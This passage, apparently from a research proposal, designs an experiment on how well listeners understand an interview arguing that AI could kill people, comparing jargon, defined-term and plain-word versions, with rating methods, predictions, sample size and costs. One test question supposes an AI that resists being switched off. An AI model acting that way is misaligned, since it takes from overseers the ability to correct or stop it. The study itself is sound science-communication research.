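- The jargon version uses terms such as "instrumental convergence" and "gradient descent" without explaining them.
- The defined-term version uses the same terms and explains each one when it first comes up.
- The plain version makes the same points in everyday words.

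A computer would assign each listener to a version at random. Since the remaining dispute is largely about missing background, each version should have two forms, making six recordings in all. In one form, the guest supplies the steps that people usually leave out, such as why almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. In the other, he spends the same amount of time on something unrelated, such as his career. Another group would hear an interview about a different topic, to show how much answers change just from taking a survey twice.

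Listeners would then explain, as if to a friend, why the guest expects AI to kill people. Raters who don't know which recording a listener heard would give credit for each of MIRI's six steps that the explanation includes. "The AI will turn evil" would get no credit, while "it would use up things we need, because that helps with nearly any goal" would get credit for step 4. The raters should include people who accept the argument and people who reject it, so that neither side alone decides what counts as understanding.

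A listener might repeat a good phrase without understanding it, so the researchers should also ask about a new case, such as whether the guest would expect an AI that designs medicines to resist being switched off, and why. Listeners would also say how likely they think the conclusion is and which step they doubt most. Half should give these opinions before they explain the argument, because Cruz and Lombrozo found that writing an explanation can change how convincing something seems.

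The main views of what went wrong in the interviews predict different results.

| View | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Insider terms lost listeners | People explain the argument better after the plain or defined-term version, even without the added steps |
| The ideas need more background and time | The added steps help in all three versions, and changing the words helps little |
| Plain words are enough | The plain version without the added steps does about as well as any other |
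| Plain words expose gaps | People explain the plain version better but accept the conclusion less often |

The researchers could also estimate how often understanding leads to acceptance. Suppose the added steps raise the share of people who can explain the argument from 20% to 50%, and the share who accept the conclusion from 30% to 33%. Then for every ten extra people who understand the argument, only one extra person accepts the conclusion. If acceptance rose to 54% instead, eight extra people would accept it for every ten who understand. This calculation assumes that the added steps persuade people only by helping them understand, but a longer explanation might also make the guest sound more expert.

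To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% acceptance, the researchers would need about 360 people for each recording, or roughly 2,500 in all. Hou and colleagues paid their participants $16.50 each for a session that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, paying the listeners would cost about $41,000.

The researchers should let people stop listening whenever they like, pay them anyway and record when they stop. Some people may stop in the first few minutes because of unfamiliar words, and an experiment that makes everybody listen to the end would not show this.
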